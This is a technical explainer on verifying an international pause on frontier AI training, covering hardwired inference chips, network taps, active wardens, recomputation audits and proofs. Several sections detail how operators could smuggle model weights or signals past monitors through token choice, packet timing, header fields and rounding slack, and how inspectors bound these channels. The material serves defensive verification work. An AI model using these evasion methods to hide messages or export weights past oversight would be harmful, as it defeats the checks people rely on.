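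Hardwired chips would also help restrict reinforcement learning, where caps work poorly. They couldn't generate attempts for a secret training run, because they can't load the latest version of the model. But if someone found a dangerous flaw in the approved model, an honest owner couldn't correct the parameters without buying new chips. Designers might leave some writable memory for small add-ons, but operators could then train those.

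### The years before the old chips are gone

The plan depends on a supply chain with very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips use. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. According to the paper, it is feasible to monitor or even halt production, and a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. Fithian told Nautilus that China has probably come closest to building the whole chain domestically but still needs foreign components.

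*The Closing Window* also describes new production as much easier to track than chips already sold. Under the hardwired pause, those older chips would stay in service until there were enough inference-only chips to replace them. Owners would then have to give them up, though the Mint article gives no date. The wait depends on how many chips manufacturers can produce each year compared with the existing stock. If the stock had doubled in the year before the pause, factories would have made half of it that year, and would need two years at the same rate to replace it chip for chip. Engineers would first have to design and test the new chips, so the whole process would probably take several years even if every government cooperated.

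During those years, inspectors would still have to verify that the old chips weren't training. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still being developed and will probably take some time to become reliable. In the meantime, he relies on any violation that matters being too large to hide easily. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which an operator would struggle to disguise as ordinary work. This argument is fair for frontier pretraining but weaker for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning spread over many sites. The Mint article also concedes that cheating could become easier to hide as training algorithms improve.

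In return for the wait, states would get more warning if a rival decided to resume large-scale training. An operator can reconnect a backend network fairly quickly, perhaps within days if the cables are still in the building. A state that had given up its training-capable chips would have to manufacture new ones first, which would give its rivals much more time to notice and respond. But they would get this extra time only if governments found nearly all the old chips. The Mint article warns that countries might abandon the pause if existing stocks are not counted comprehensively enough, and any hidden stock would become more valuable as the legal chips disappeared.

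Some objections are economic. Companies would have to retire expensive equipment before it wore out, and the developers of the approved models could exploit a monopoly unless regulators stopped them. Hardwired chips would make this worse, because customers would need different hardware to switch models. Another objection is that the plan would hold back AI, but that is its stated purpose. The plan also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Inspectors at a preserve would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which is harder than confirming that nobody is training at all.

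A pause on training also wouldn't stop all progress. People could still give an approved model better tools or more computing time for each answer. *The Closing Window* counts this kind of inference scaling among the developments that could weaken governments' control over AI. Chips that make inference cheaper would encourage such scaling.

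## Recording what enters and leaves the servers

Caps and memory wipes limit how much an operator can train, but they give inspectors little evidence of what the chips did. Network taps can provide that evidence. Cankaya's 2026 reference design places taps on the links out of a group of racks. Its principle is to record everything, hand over only commitments, and inspect random samples later. Separate machines check the samples, so the taps can be very simple.

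### One request, from prompt to manifest

Suppose a user asks the model at the example site to summarize a contract. In Cankaya's design, capture works like this:

1. The request crosses the boundary of a monitored group of racks on a frontend link, and the reply leaves on the same link. The tap receives both mixed with everything else on the link, such as administrators' commands, file transfers and other users' conversations.
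2. The tap hashes the contents of the packets in groups. It reads the headers only to find where the contents begin, and it can't tell a contract from a video.
3. A splitter on a separate fiber delivers the same hashes to the operator and the inspecting party. Each side notes the arrival time itself, because the last digits of a timestamp from the tap could carry hidden information.
4. The operator calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has sent only what it should.
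5. The operator stores the plaintext and adds an entry to a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic was. For example, one run of hashes might be the reply about the contract and the next a file download.

The manifest contains only the operator's claims, but these can later be checked against the hashed data. Cankaya suggests a private version, with the tokens and numerical details needed to repeat a computation, and an optional public version with broad labels. The public labels would let inspectors ask for a particular kind of record. Without them, inspectors would have to choose stretches of data long enough to contain whole files, because the hash groups cut files at arbitrary points.

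An operator that can't produce data matching a chosen hash fails the check. Honest operators would therefore need reliable backups, since data lost to a broken disk would look the same as evidence destroyed on purpose.

### How many racks share a boundary

A tap records only what crosses the group's boundary, so a larger group could do more training unrecorded. The table assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as at the example site.

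| Racks inside each boundary | Boundaries at the site | Chips inside each | Time for 10²⁶ operations inside one boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 72 | 44 years |
| 4 | 250 | 288 | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 72,000 | 16 days |

A single boundary around the building is the easiest to guard, because only a few fibers leave it. For inference, though, Cankaya suggests groups as small as a few hundred chips. A group that size is large enough for a model to span several racks, and for racks to exchange stored keys and values, without sending this heavy traffic through a tap. The example model fits in one rack, so its operator could accept even smaller groups, but these would require installing and protecting many more taps.

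Even if the monitored boundary surrounds the whole site, someone who secretly trains a model inside it still has to use the model. To use it elsewhere, they must send about 1 TB of parameters through the tap or carry them past the guards on a disk. To use it on site, they must answer users with an unlisted model, which recomputing a sample of the replies should expose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore claims only that frontend taps stop the results of secret work from getting out, not that they stop the work itself. Memory wipes would complement the taps by deleting any results that haven't left yet.

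### Which links to tap

Cankaya's feasibility study of taps, updated in April 2026, compares three kinds of link. Its cost estimates are shares of the whole datacenter's cost and cover parts but not guards or other physical security.

| Link | What it carries | What the tap would record | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Prompts, replies, commands, files | Everything | Under 0.01% |
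| Storage | Models, training data, checkpoints | Hashes of everything | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Backend, optical links only | Gradients and other tensors | A random sample | 0.2% to 1.5% |

Frontend traffic is cheap to record because text is small. Chat services often wrap each token they stream in labels and punctuation, for a total of about 250 bytes. Cankaya calculates that a group of 256 Nvidia chips producing 385,000 tokens a second would send 96 MB/s this way, which a basic network card could handle. He assumes a hundred times more traffic because he had no data on what else crosses the frontend of a real AI datacenter. Even with that assumption, the parts for a site of 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for the datacenter.

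The wrappers matter more if the site also has a bandwidth cap. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate assumed in the *Fingerprinting* paper, a rack at the example site would produce 288 KB/s of bare tokens but 29 MB/s of wrapped ones, nearly three times a 10 MB/s cap. The operator could avoid this by adding the wrappers outside the boundary.

Frontend records are also the easiest to interpret. A prompt and reply show what the model was doing, but a block of numbers from the backend means little unless the inspector knows which job, layer and training step it belongs to. Storage taps are second on Cankaya's list because they show when a rack loads an unknown model or saves checkpoints. Backend taps provide the most direct evidence of training but are the hardest to build.

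### Splitting the light or re-sending the packets

A passive tap on an optical fiber is a piece of glass that diverts part of the light, typically 5% or 10%, to a recorder. It suits the backend because it adds no delay and can't alter the traffic. But it weakens the main signal, and fast links can tolerate little loss. Cankaya estimates that single-mode fiber, the long-distance type, could tolerate such a tap. The cheaper multimode fiber that many sites use over short distances mostly couldn't, unless the operator replaced the optical equipment at both ends. Even a 10% loss would probably cause noticeably more link failures across a large site.

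An active tap receives each packet and sends it out again, so it can clean the packet on the way. But it adds delay and is another machine that can break. Cankaya gives the example of a 256-chip group that earns $100,000 a day from its replies and would earn nothing while its only tap was down. He therefore prefers active taps on the frontend, where users won't notice a few milliseconds of delay, with spare hardware in case of failure.

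According to Cankaya, Amodo's technical assessment of tapping compares technologies by optical losses, reliability and delay, and the company is still investigating whether passive splitting works at the speeds of modern links, 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. If it doesn't, inspectors may have to rely on frontend taps for some time.

The hashing itself looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that a $4,000 field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, could hash about 410 gigabits per second with 13% of its logic. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* benchmarks hashing on ordinary processors and on data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, Amodo has also used DPUs to prototype bandwidth limits, so one card might be able to cap and record the traffic. But a programmable card gives attackers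 more to exploit than the fixed circuits Cankaya wants.

### How much traffic one hash covers

Hashing packets in smaller groups produces more hashes to store. If the example site streamed every token in its own packet, it would send 144 million packets a second. Storing one hash per packet would take 145 petabytes (PB) a year, while storing one hash per 100 packets would take about 1.5 PB.

The operator's plaintext takes up more space than either. At 200 bytes per token, the example site would have to store 908 PB a year. At the *Fingerprinting* paper's price of €500 for a 28 TB hard drive, the drives for one copy would cost €16 million. That excludes servers, electricity and backups, but it is small next to the price of 72,000 AI chips. According to the paper, the operator could also save only the tokens and rebuild the wrappers when needed, which would shrink the archive to about 9 PB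 at two bytes per token.

Hashing packets in large groups makes checking slower, because inspectors must reproduce everything a hash covers to test it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and two replies of 120 and 70 packets leave one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 packets of the second, so the operator has to supply both prompts. Testing a single hash for a whole month would mean repeating a month of work.

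Very small groups also endanger privacy. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if a hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the inspecting party could hash every possible token and find the match. The *Fingerprinting* paper estimates that one specialized chip could guess ordinary text of up to about seven tokens within a month. It recommends at least ten tokens per wrapper, or groups of around 100 packets, to make guessing infeasible.

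### Removing hidden messages from packets

Hashing packet contents doesn't cover information hidden in the packets' headers or timing. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls his device a "border patrol" and also has it erase any signal that nobody could check later. A device that does this is called an active warden.

The sender can freely choose the values of some header fields. For instance, a computer that opens a connection picks a port number, and choosing between 5000 and 5001 can convey one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 MB a day, and using the full range of usual port numbers would carry about 15 times as much. The warden replaces the chosen number with a random one and keeps a table so that it can direct replies to the right place. It also randomizes other free fields and fills padding with zeros. The random numbers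 must come from a procedure that neither side controls, because whoever picked them could use them to send messages.

An operator could also signal through the timing of packets, so the design in the *Fingerprinting* paper holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit link, the operator could still convey about 19 bits in each window by varying the number of packets, and far more by varying their order. The design therefore fixes both the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections. The operator can then signal only by opening and closing connections, which is much slower.

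Researchers at Rice University built a fast warden, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch, but they designed it for an owner who trusts the device. Cankaya says nobody has built a warden directly into the circuits of an FPGA, which a treaty would probably require. The *Fingerprinting* design has not been tested in hardware. A Python simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits per second, but one rack streaming wrapped tokens at full speed would need 230. According to the paper, specialized hardware should easily close this gap, and a small team could build a first device in a few months.

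### Who records traffic already

The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices made by Arista to tap, timestamp and capture its network traffic. EU financial rules require this kind of evidence, and traders sometimes have a motive to hide what they did. Cankaya also mentions equipment for legal wiretaps at roughly 100 US telecommunications providers. Until May 2026, a government logging standard required US federal agencies at its highest level to keep complete packet records for 72 hours.

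These examples show that recording high-speed traffic without loss is routine engineering. They are weaker evidence that it would work under a treaty, because an exchange can choose and run its own recorders, and none of these systems has to satisfy two hostile governments. A year of storage is also about 120 times as long as 72 hours.

### Traffic that nobody can explain

The method works best if inspectors can recalculate every outgoing byte from the recorded inputs and the declared state of the machines. Real servers also send chip temperatures, fan speeds and precise clock readings, which inspectors cannot recalculate, so an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya would require servers to report these readings less often and in rigid formats. He guesses that this could reduce hidden traffic through the frontend to around 100 bits per second. At that rate, sending out the example model's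 parameters would take about 2,500 years.

That estimate presumably depends on inspectors being able to reproduce the model's replies almost exactly. If rounding differences between machines force them to tolerate small deviations, the replies themselves can carry hidden data. The *Fingerprinting* paper puts this at roughly 0.1 bits per token even with a good check. At that rate, the example site running at full speed could leak 14 megabits per second, enough to export 1 TB in about six days. This worst case assumes the operator controls every reply, but it makes exact recomputation far more important than further work on headers and timing. By comparison, an operator who disguised signals as hardware failures could get only a few hundred bits a day out of the example site before the failure rate looked suspicious.

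*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that tries to limit the amount of unexplained information, assuming that some will remain. Inspectors pick an output at random and measure how well a permitted computation predicts it from the recorded inputs. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output can contain.

None of these measures controls what enters the servers. Users can type anything, so an operator could hide instructions or training data in ordinary-looking prompts. The *Fingerprinting* paper leaves this problem to future work, so the approach depends on controlling what leaves the servers.

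### Packets that an honest operator can't reproduce

A hash is useless unless the operator still has the exact bytes that were hashed. Operators rarely keep packet headers, and a single missing random number in a header changes the hash. The tap can avoid this problem by hashing only the contents, as the *Fingerprinting* design does. Cankaya estimates that recording the headers too would roughly triple the storage.

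Operating systems also divide the same data into packets differently from one run to the next, so repeating a computation may produce the correct reply split into different packets. The operator can store the original stream or use network software that always divides the data the same way. Cankaya says unpublished research has demonstrated such software on several machines.

Encryption is a harder problem. The *Fingerprinting* paper places its tap just inside the point where users' encrypted connections end, so the tap normally receives plaintext. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, it can store the keys and supply them later. But a trusted execution environment may hide the keys even from the operator, which then could not decrypt its own record. Cankaya suggests leaving the tapped links unencrypted or using an active tap that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic.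 Two of the main verification methods, network taps and chip reports, could therefore conflict, because the racks that produce the best chip reports also encrypt the most.

### Training spread over several groups or sites

An operator could divide a training run among many monitored groups so that no single group appears to do much. The simplest defense is to allow no backend links between groups, so that gradients have to leave through a frontend tap.

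At the example site, with one rack per island, standard training would send 2 TB through each tap at every step, which inspectors would notice from the volume alone. The compressed method used for Covenant-72B would send 27 GB for every five minutes of computation, or 90 MB/s. That is still three times the rack's rate when streaming replies at full speed, so most randomly chosen records would contain traffic that couldn't be honestly explained in the manifest.

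An operator could send the updates more slowly. To keep them to 1% of a rack's normal traffic, it would have to spread each one over 26 hours, which would make training about 300 times slower. Even then, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding one. If the operator hid the updates in the wording of replies, at 0.1 bits per token, each exchange would take 174 days. So a leak large enough to export a finished model may be far too small to train one across islands. The same reasoning applies to separate buildings, even if inspectors don't know about the building at the other end, because they check what leaves the one they monitor.

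Islands aren't practical if a model needs more chips than one group contains, or if an agreement permits some training at the site. The backend must then stay connected, and it carries too much data to record in full. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every optical link between groups and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. For a group of 256 chips with 256 such links, the recorder would capture about 0.01% of the traffic, and the equipment would cost around $25,000, or 0.2% of the group's price.

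Such a small sample is enough to detect large-scale training. If each rack at the example site sent 2 TB of gradients per step, the recorder would capture an average of 200 MB per rack per step, at times the operator couldn't predict. Cankaya proposes that the operator label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that inspectors could repeat that part of the computation and compare the result with the sample. The tap might have to store the samples itself, because the operator can't keep all its backend traffic for inspectors.

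Random sampling can't reach copper links, because they carry no light for a splitter to divert. Tapping them would require help from the makers of switches or signal boosters and, Cankaya estimates, at least a year before production could start. Traffic inside each 72-chip rack therefore goes unrecorded, which is tolerable for large training runs because a single rack is so slow. Google's systems are more worrying, since they can join more than 9,000 chips before any traffic reaches the outer links. At the speed assumed for the example site, 9,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months without sending traffic through an outer backend tap. Inspectors of these systems would have to rely on the frontend and storage taps, unless Google changed the optical links inside them.

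## Checking a sample of the recorded work

The hashes from the network taps have little value as evidence until someone tests a few of them. In the audit that Cankaya proposes, the test begins only after the inspecting party already holds the hashes:

1. The inspecting party picks one of its hashes at random and asks the operator to account for it.
2. The operator fetches the plaintext behind that hash, along with the manifest entry and the details needed to repeat the computation, and loads everything into machines in a protected room.
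3. One machine hashes the plaintext and compares the result with the inspecting party's copy.
4. If they match, another machine runs the declared model on the recorded prompt and compares its output with the recorded reply.
5. The room releases a verdict in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "pass" or "fail at step 4".

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar audit for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model they can't inspect. It distinguishes the integrity of the stored data, which the hash test checks, from the correctness of the computation, which only recomputation can establish. The hash test has to come first, because recomputing from a record that the operator could have rewritten is pointless. The system also records intermediate results between certain layers, so a customer can recompute one block of layers without running the rest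 of the model. This could greatly reduce the computation needed to check a trillion-parameter model, although the operator would have to hash far more data.

An audit can fail in several ways:

| What happens | What it means | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The operator produces no plaintext | It can't or won't account for the traffic | A broken disk |
| The plaintext doesn't match the hash | The record changed after the commitment | A storage error |
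| The recomputed output differs | The declared model, input or settings didn't produce this reply | A faulty chip or an unrecorded setting |
| The output matches, but the model or program isn't approved | The operator honestly recorded forbidden work | An outdated list |

Most of the technical research concerns the third row, because honest machines often fail to reproduce their own output exactly.

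### Why the same model gives different replies

AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A large model performs billions of such additions for every token.

The software uses the order that runs fastest, which depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many chips share the work of each layer. It also depends on the batch size, the number of requests processed together, which changes from moment to moment on a busy server. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through.

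Most of these differences have no visible effect. But when two candidate tokens have almost the same score, rounding can decide between them, and the model then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

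An inspector therefore has to accept small differences to avoid accusing honest operators, but a dishonest operator could exploit this tolerance. The operator could choose among the acceptable tokens to encode hidden data (steganography). It could also run undeclared work alongside a declared request and blame the altered rounding on normal variation.

### Measuring how far a reply strays

Services usually pick tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can generate them again. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. The checking machine calculates the same totals and then, for each token in the reply, a margin:

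margin = highest total − total of the token that the operator reported

The margin is zero if both machines chose the same token, and small if rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens. A different model or the wrong seed produces larger margins. The checking machine caps extreme values, averages the margins over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs. It already has the finished reply, so it can process all the tokens together as if they were a prompt, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the reply.

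With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the method could detect a model quantized to four bits, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. Within 300 tokens, the quantized model had a higher average margin than a model run honestly in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Some other changes took a few thousand tokens to detect. The method was weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of older and newer chips, because the threshold then had to allow for more variation.

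A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's intermediate results and needs only two tokens to detect the same quantization. But it can't show that the model generated the text, because an operator could write any text, run the model over it and submit valid fingerprints. A treaty would therefore need the token method as well.

The token method also depends on who controls the seed, because an operator who could choose it might try many seeds until the reply contained the message it wanted. So the two sides should derive each seed from values the operator can't adjust, such as a random number from the inspecting party combined with a request counter.

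### How much data could leak through the slack

Detecting a few hidden bits in a reply is harder than detecting a quantized model. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data an attacker who controls the server could smuggle out in replies without triggering an alarm. Their checking machine estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token with the given seed, and flags the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, the attacker has to choose among the remaining tokens. A position with only one acceptable token can't carry any hidden data, and a position with two can carry at most one bit. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a mismatched token that the machine ignored could carry more than 17 bits.

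The method was tested on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the 30-billion-parameter model, checking cut the amount of data that could be hidden in replies to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, which makes stealing a model at least 200 times slower. For example, if a service sends out 1 TB a day, a thief would need more than 200 days to extract a 1 TB model, instead of one.

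The example site would be much less protected because it sends out more text. At full speed it sends 288 MB/s of replies, and half a percent of that is 1.4 MB/s, enough to export a 1 TB model in about eight days. This is close to the six days implied by the *Fingerprinting* paper's estimate. Keeping the model from leaking out for a year would require cutting the slack from 0.5% to about 0.01%, 50 times better than the published result.

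The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1%, but a list of contributions gives 0.01%. An audit of a million honest tokens might therefore flag about 100 of them or nearly 10,000. Inspectors who check the results every day also have more chances to raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this problem with statistics suited to continuous monitoring.

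Rinberg and colleagues also had a different situation in mind, in which a company protects its model from someone who has broken into its servers. They assume complete logs that nobody can alter, a trustworthy checking machine, a secret random choice of records and no side channels. The company can arrange most of this itself, but an inspecting party under a treaty would have to confirm each condition independently.

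### Reproducing every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that inspectors can avoid most of this slack. Cankaya ran a range of models on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary, unmodified serving software. When the type of chip, software, number format, parallel layout and batch size stayed the same, repeated runs nearly always produced bit-identical results, even on different physical chips. Changing the number of requests in the batch could alter the result, but changing the contents of the other requests never did.

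The exceptions came from atomic additions, instructions that add partial results in whatever order they finish, which is unpredictable. In Cankaya's tests, this affected only some models with parameters stored as integers. For one of these, he restored exact agreement by switching to another software routine.

To make replies exactly reproducible, the operator would avoid atomic additions and record:

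- the type of chip
- the exact parameters, in the number format used
- how the chips divided up the model, both for reading prompts and for writing replies
- the version of every piece of software, including custom routines
- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it normally takes one whole number per forward pass. The operator can also commit to the hash of a single intermediate result from the last layer. Since that result depends on nearly all the earlier calculations, a match is strong evidence that they were correct.

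The inspecting party may not own the operator's type of chip, or may not trust it. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how Nvidia chips round numbers. He tested it mainly on separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model. In the attention part, which relates each token to earlier ones, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip. For the other main part, the program's results exactly matched those from four types of chip.

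This imitation is slow, but the sample can be small. Cankaya considers 3,200 conversations averaging 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Checking them in a day would take about three server processors, or perhaps 30 once he allows for imitating the chips. If 0.1% of conversations were false, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 0.01% were false, the same chance would require ten times as many checks.

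These figures are somewhat too favorable, because the 3,200 conversations come from only 50 batches of 64. If an operator falsified whole batches, inspectors would effectively have only 50 random samples, and finding all 50 clean would give 95% confidence only that less than 5.8% of batches are false. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 batches and 60 times as much computing, or around 1,800 processors, which is still feasible for a site with 72,000 AI chips.

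A bigger question is whether exact reproduction works on frontier systems. The model that Cankaya imitated is 250 times smaller than the one at the example site, and his program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other makers. He expects both to be possible, and mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when he reran them on the same type of chip. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) is more cautious. It lists more to record, including the state of caches, the order of requests and the placement of work on the chips, and warns that even a complete list doesn't guarantee an exact match.

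### What repeatable serving costs

An operator can also use software that gives the same result at every batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for routines that Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, though the company has also reported an overhead of 5%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal for the routines behind its V4 models. At the example site, a 5% loss would equal the output of 3,600 chips, and a 20% loss would equal the output of 14,400.

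*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on this principle, in which verification only requires comparing two strings of bytes. To make this possible, operators have to fix the exact driver version, turn off automatic tuning and forbid atomic additions.

However, batch-independent software removes a clue that treaty inspectors could use to find undeclared requests. With ordinary software, an extra request hidden in a batch may change the rounding of the declared replies, so recomputing those replies with the declared batch size can reveal it. Cankaya found that neighboring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, so the clue isn't completely reliable. He suggests that a treaty could require operators to use software whose rounding does depend on whatever inspectors want to check.

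Rounding can also help inspectors find out why a check failed. In Cankaya's experiments, the number format had the largest effect on the results, followed by the software routine for attention and then the type of chip. Batch size usually mattered less. A wrongly recorded batch size is therefore unlikely to explain a large discrepancy, and inspectors could start by asking about the number format.

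### A training step can pass the same check

Even a perfect match shows only that the declared program produced the recorded output, and that program might be training a model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced. The system repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched to the last bit. If an operator recorded such steps honestly, they would pass both the hash test and the recomputation.

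The *Fingerprinting* paper leaves this problem open. Its goal is to provide evidence of what ran, not to judge whether the declared work obeys the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had already separated these two goals.

Inspectors who read a program may still be unable to tell whether it trains a model, because the operator might have written it to be confusing or used a training method that nobody outside has seen. Also, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide this kind of question for every possible program. Inspectors therefore need either a list of permitted programs or a limit that training can't meet.

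### Running only approved code on a trusted machine

With an approved list, the checking machine accepts only inference programs that both sides have examined and models whose parameters match an approved commitment. A record that requires any other program fails the audit, so inspectors never have to work out what an unfamiliar program does. The inspecting party must control or trust this machine, because an operator who controlled it could make it report a match every time.

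The operator still worries about leaks, and a slow connection only partly solves the problem. If only 1,000 bits per second could leave the room, stealing a terabyte of parameters would take about 250 years. But a valuable algorithm can be short enough to describe in a page of text, which would take about 20 seconds to send at the same rate.

Because of these problems, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes starting with traffic limits, which are simpler, and adding recomputation later. Lucid Computing acknowledges that recomputation can give stronger guarantees. Its objections include the cost of the extra chips and the need for developers to redesign software that doesn't behave the same way each time it runs. It considers the most critical obstacle to be arranging access that both auditors and AI companies would trust.

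A list of approved models also doesn't control what happens to their output, which is partly why *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that current prototypes of inference verification are probably ineffective.

### Limiting the size of every computation

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a limit that doesn't require inspectors to read the program. They call a workload compartmentalized if its traffic can be divided into pairs of inputs and outputs that all meet three conditions:

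- size of the input ≤ a
- size of the output ≤ b
- computing needed to get from the input to the output ≤ c

Every computation starts from the same frozen parameters and code, which the operator has already committed to. Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally works within these limits, while frontier training can't, even with algorithms designed to get around them.

Suppose the limits allow requests of up to a million tokens, or about 2 MB. An operator wants to train secretly on a trillion tokens, 30 to 100 times fewer than modern pretraining uses. If it declared the entire run as one computation, the input would be 2 TB, a million times the limit, and the run would need about a million times more computing than a normal request.

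The operator could divide the run into steps that each handle only a million tokens, but every step needs the parameters and optimizer averages from the previous one. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, this training state takes up 10 to 20 TB, or 5 to 10 million times the 2 MB limit. If the operator left it out of the record, the audit would fail, because the checking machine would start from the frozen parameters and produce a different output.

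Fine-tuning exceeds the limit by a smaller margin. Training an add-on with 100 million parameters requires roughly 1 GB of state, or 500 times the limit, because each parameter takes two bytes and its optimizer averages take eight. An add-on with 10 million parameters would need only 50 times the limit, and clever compression might close some of that gap. The method therefore suits a ban on large training runs better than a ban on every model update.

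Inspectors would also have to limit how often the operator replaces the frozen model. Otherwise the operator could train in short stages and declare each result as a new starting point. One replacement a month might be enough for ordinary upgrades, and it would make training in stages extremely slow.

The main attraction is privacy, because the operator can repeat the computation on its own machine while the inspector sees only hashes, sizes and the time taken. The inspector still has to make sure that the machine starts with only the frozen model in memory, perhaps with a memory wipe.

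| | Approved code on a trusted machine | Size limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspecting party must trust | The checking machine | The measurements, and that the machine starts clean |
| What the checking machine could leak to the inspecting party | Parameters, code and conversations | Very little, if the operator controls it |
| Large training runs | Fail | Fail |
| Small fine-tuning jobs | Fail | Might pass if the limits are loose |
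| Unapproved models | Fail | Pass, unless the commitment must be on a list |

The proposal depends on a claim about training algorithms that don't exist yet, so it needs thorough outside review before a treaty relies on it. If the claim is correct, size limits could be easier for both sides to accept than a machine that handles all of the operator's secrets.

### What one percent of the site can check

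Checking machines with 1% of the example site's computing power would be equivalent to 720 chips. Each recomputation might take ten times as much computing as the original, because the machines have to imitate a different type of chip. At that rate, they could repeat one computation in 1,000.

If the site keeps 100 million records a day, this amounts to 100,000 checks. If every check passes, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 3,000 of the day's records are false. With outputs limited to 2 MB each, those 3,000 records could carry at most 6 GB out of the building, or 0.6% of the model's parameters. Exporting the whole model this way would take 500,000 false records, and the sample would be practically certain to include at least one of them.

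The budget therefore seems generous, and inspectors might need much less. But these checks cover only recorded work, so the operator still has to account for the rest of the site's capacity, a task that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls compute accounting.

Recomputation can also help limit hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) estimates how much hidden work could fit within a site's measured power use. With only a power meter and the declared number format, the worst-case bound is 1.16 on the paper's scale. If the inspecting party repeats the declared work on its own hardware and measures how much power it uses, the bound falls to 0.34. Adding all the paper's other restrictions lowers it to 0.059, but some of these are assumptions about what the cheater is trying to do.

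### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the checking machine. They would keep the model's parameters hidden, but existing systems generally reveal its architecture, which a developer may also want to keep secret.

To show that the program was allowed, the proof would also have to cover one of the earlier tests, by proving either that the parameters are on the approved list or that the computation stayed within the size limits.

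The usual objection is that the proofs take too long to generate. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to generate the commitment. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an extrapolation from these figures that the proofs for a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for an audit, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. Once the reply is finished, a single forward pass can cover all of it.

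In 2026, a researcher tested proofs for single tokens on very small models. Making a proof took over a million times as long as running the model. For zkLLM, it took about 1,500 times as long, assuming a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second and would finish the forward pass in about half a second. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. The developers of zkLLM wrote special methods for language models and spread the fixed overhead over 2,048 tokens and very large calculations. A tiny model runs so quickly that almost any fixed overhead takes far longer than the model itself.

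### Proving one token in a billion

The same researcher argued that even a million-fold overhead could be practical, because the operator needs to prove only a random sample. If the operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it can prove one token in a billion. It could then produce about a billion false tokens, on average, before a challenge exposed it. At two bytes each, those tokens could carry 2 GB of hidden data. The example site at full speed produces a billion tokens in seven seconds, so even at this low rate it would face more than 12,000 challenges a day.

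Specialists in these proofs objected that a token depends on all the text before it. If the proof had to cover every earlier token, a context of 10,000 tokens would make it require about 10,000 times as much computation. The example site could then complete only about one proof a day, so 3,000 proofs would take eight years. The specialists added that solutions were on the way.

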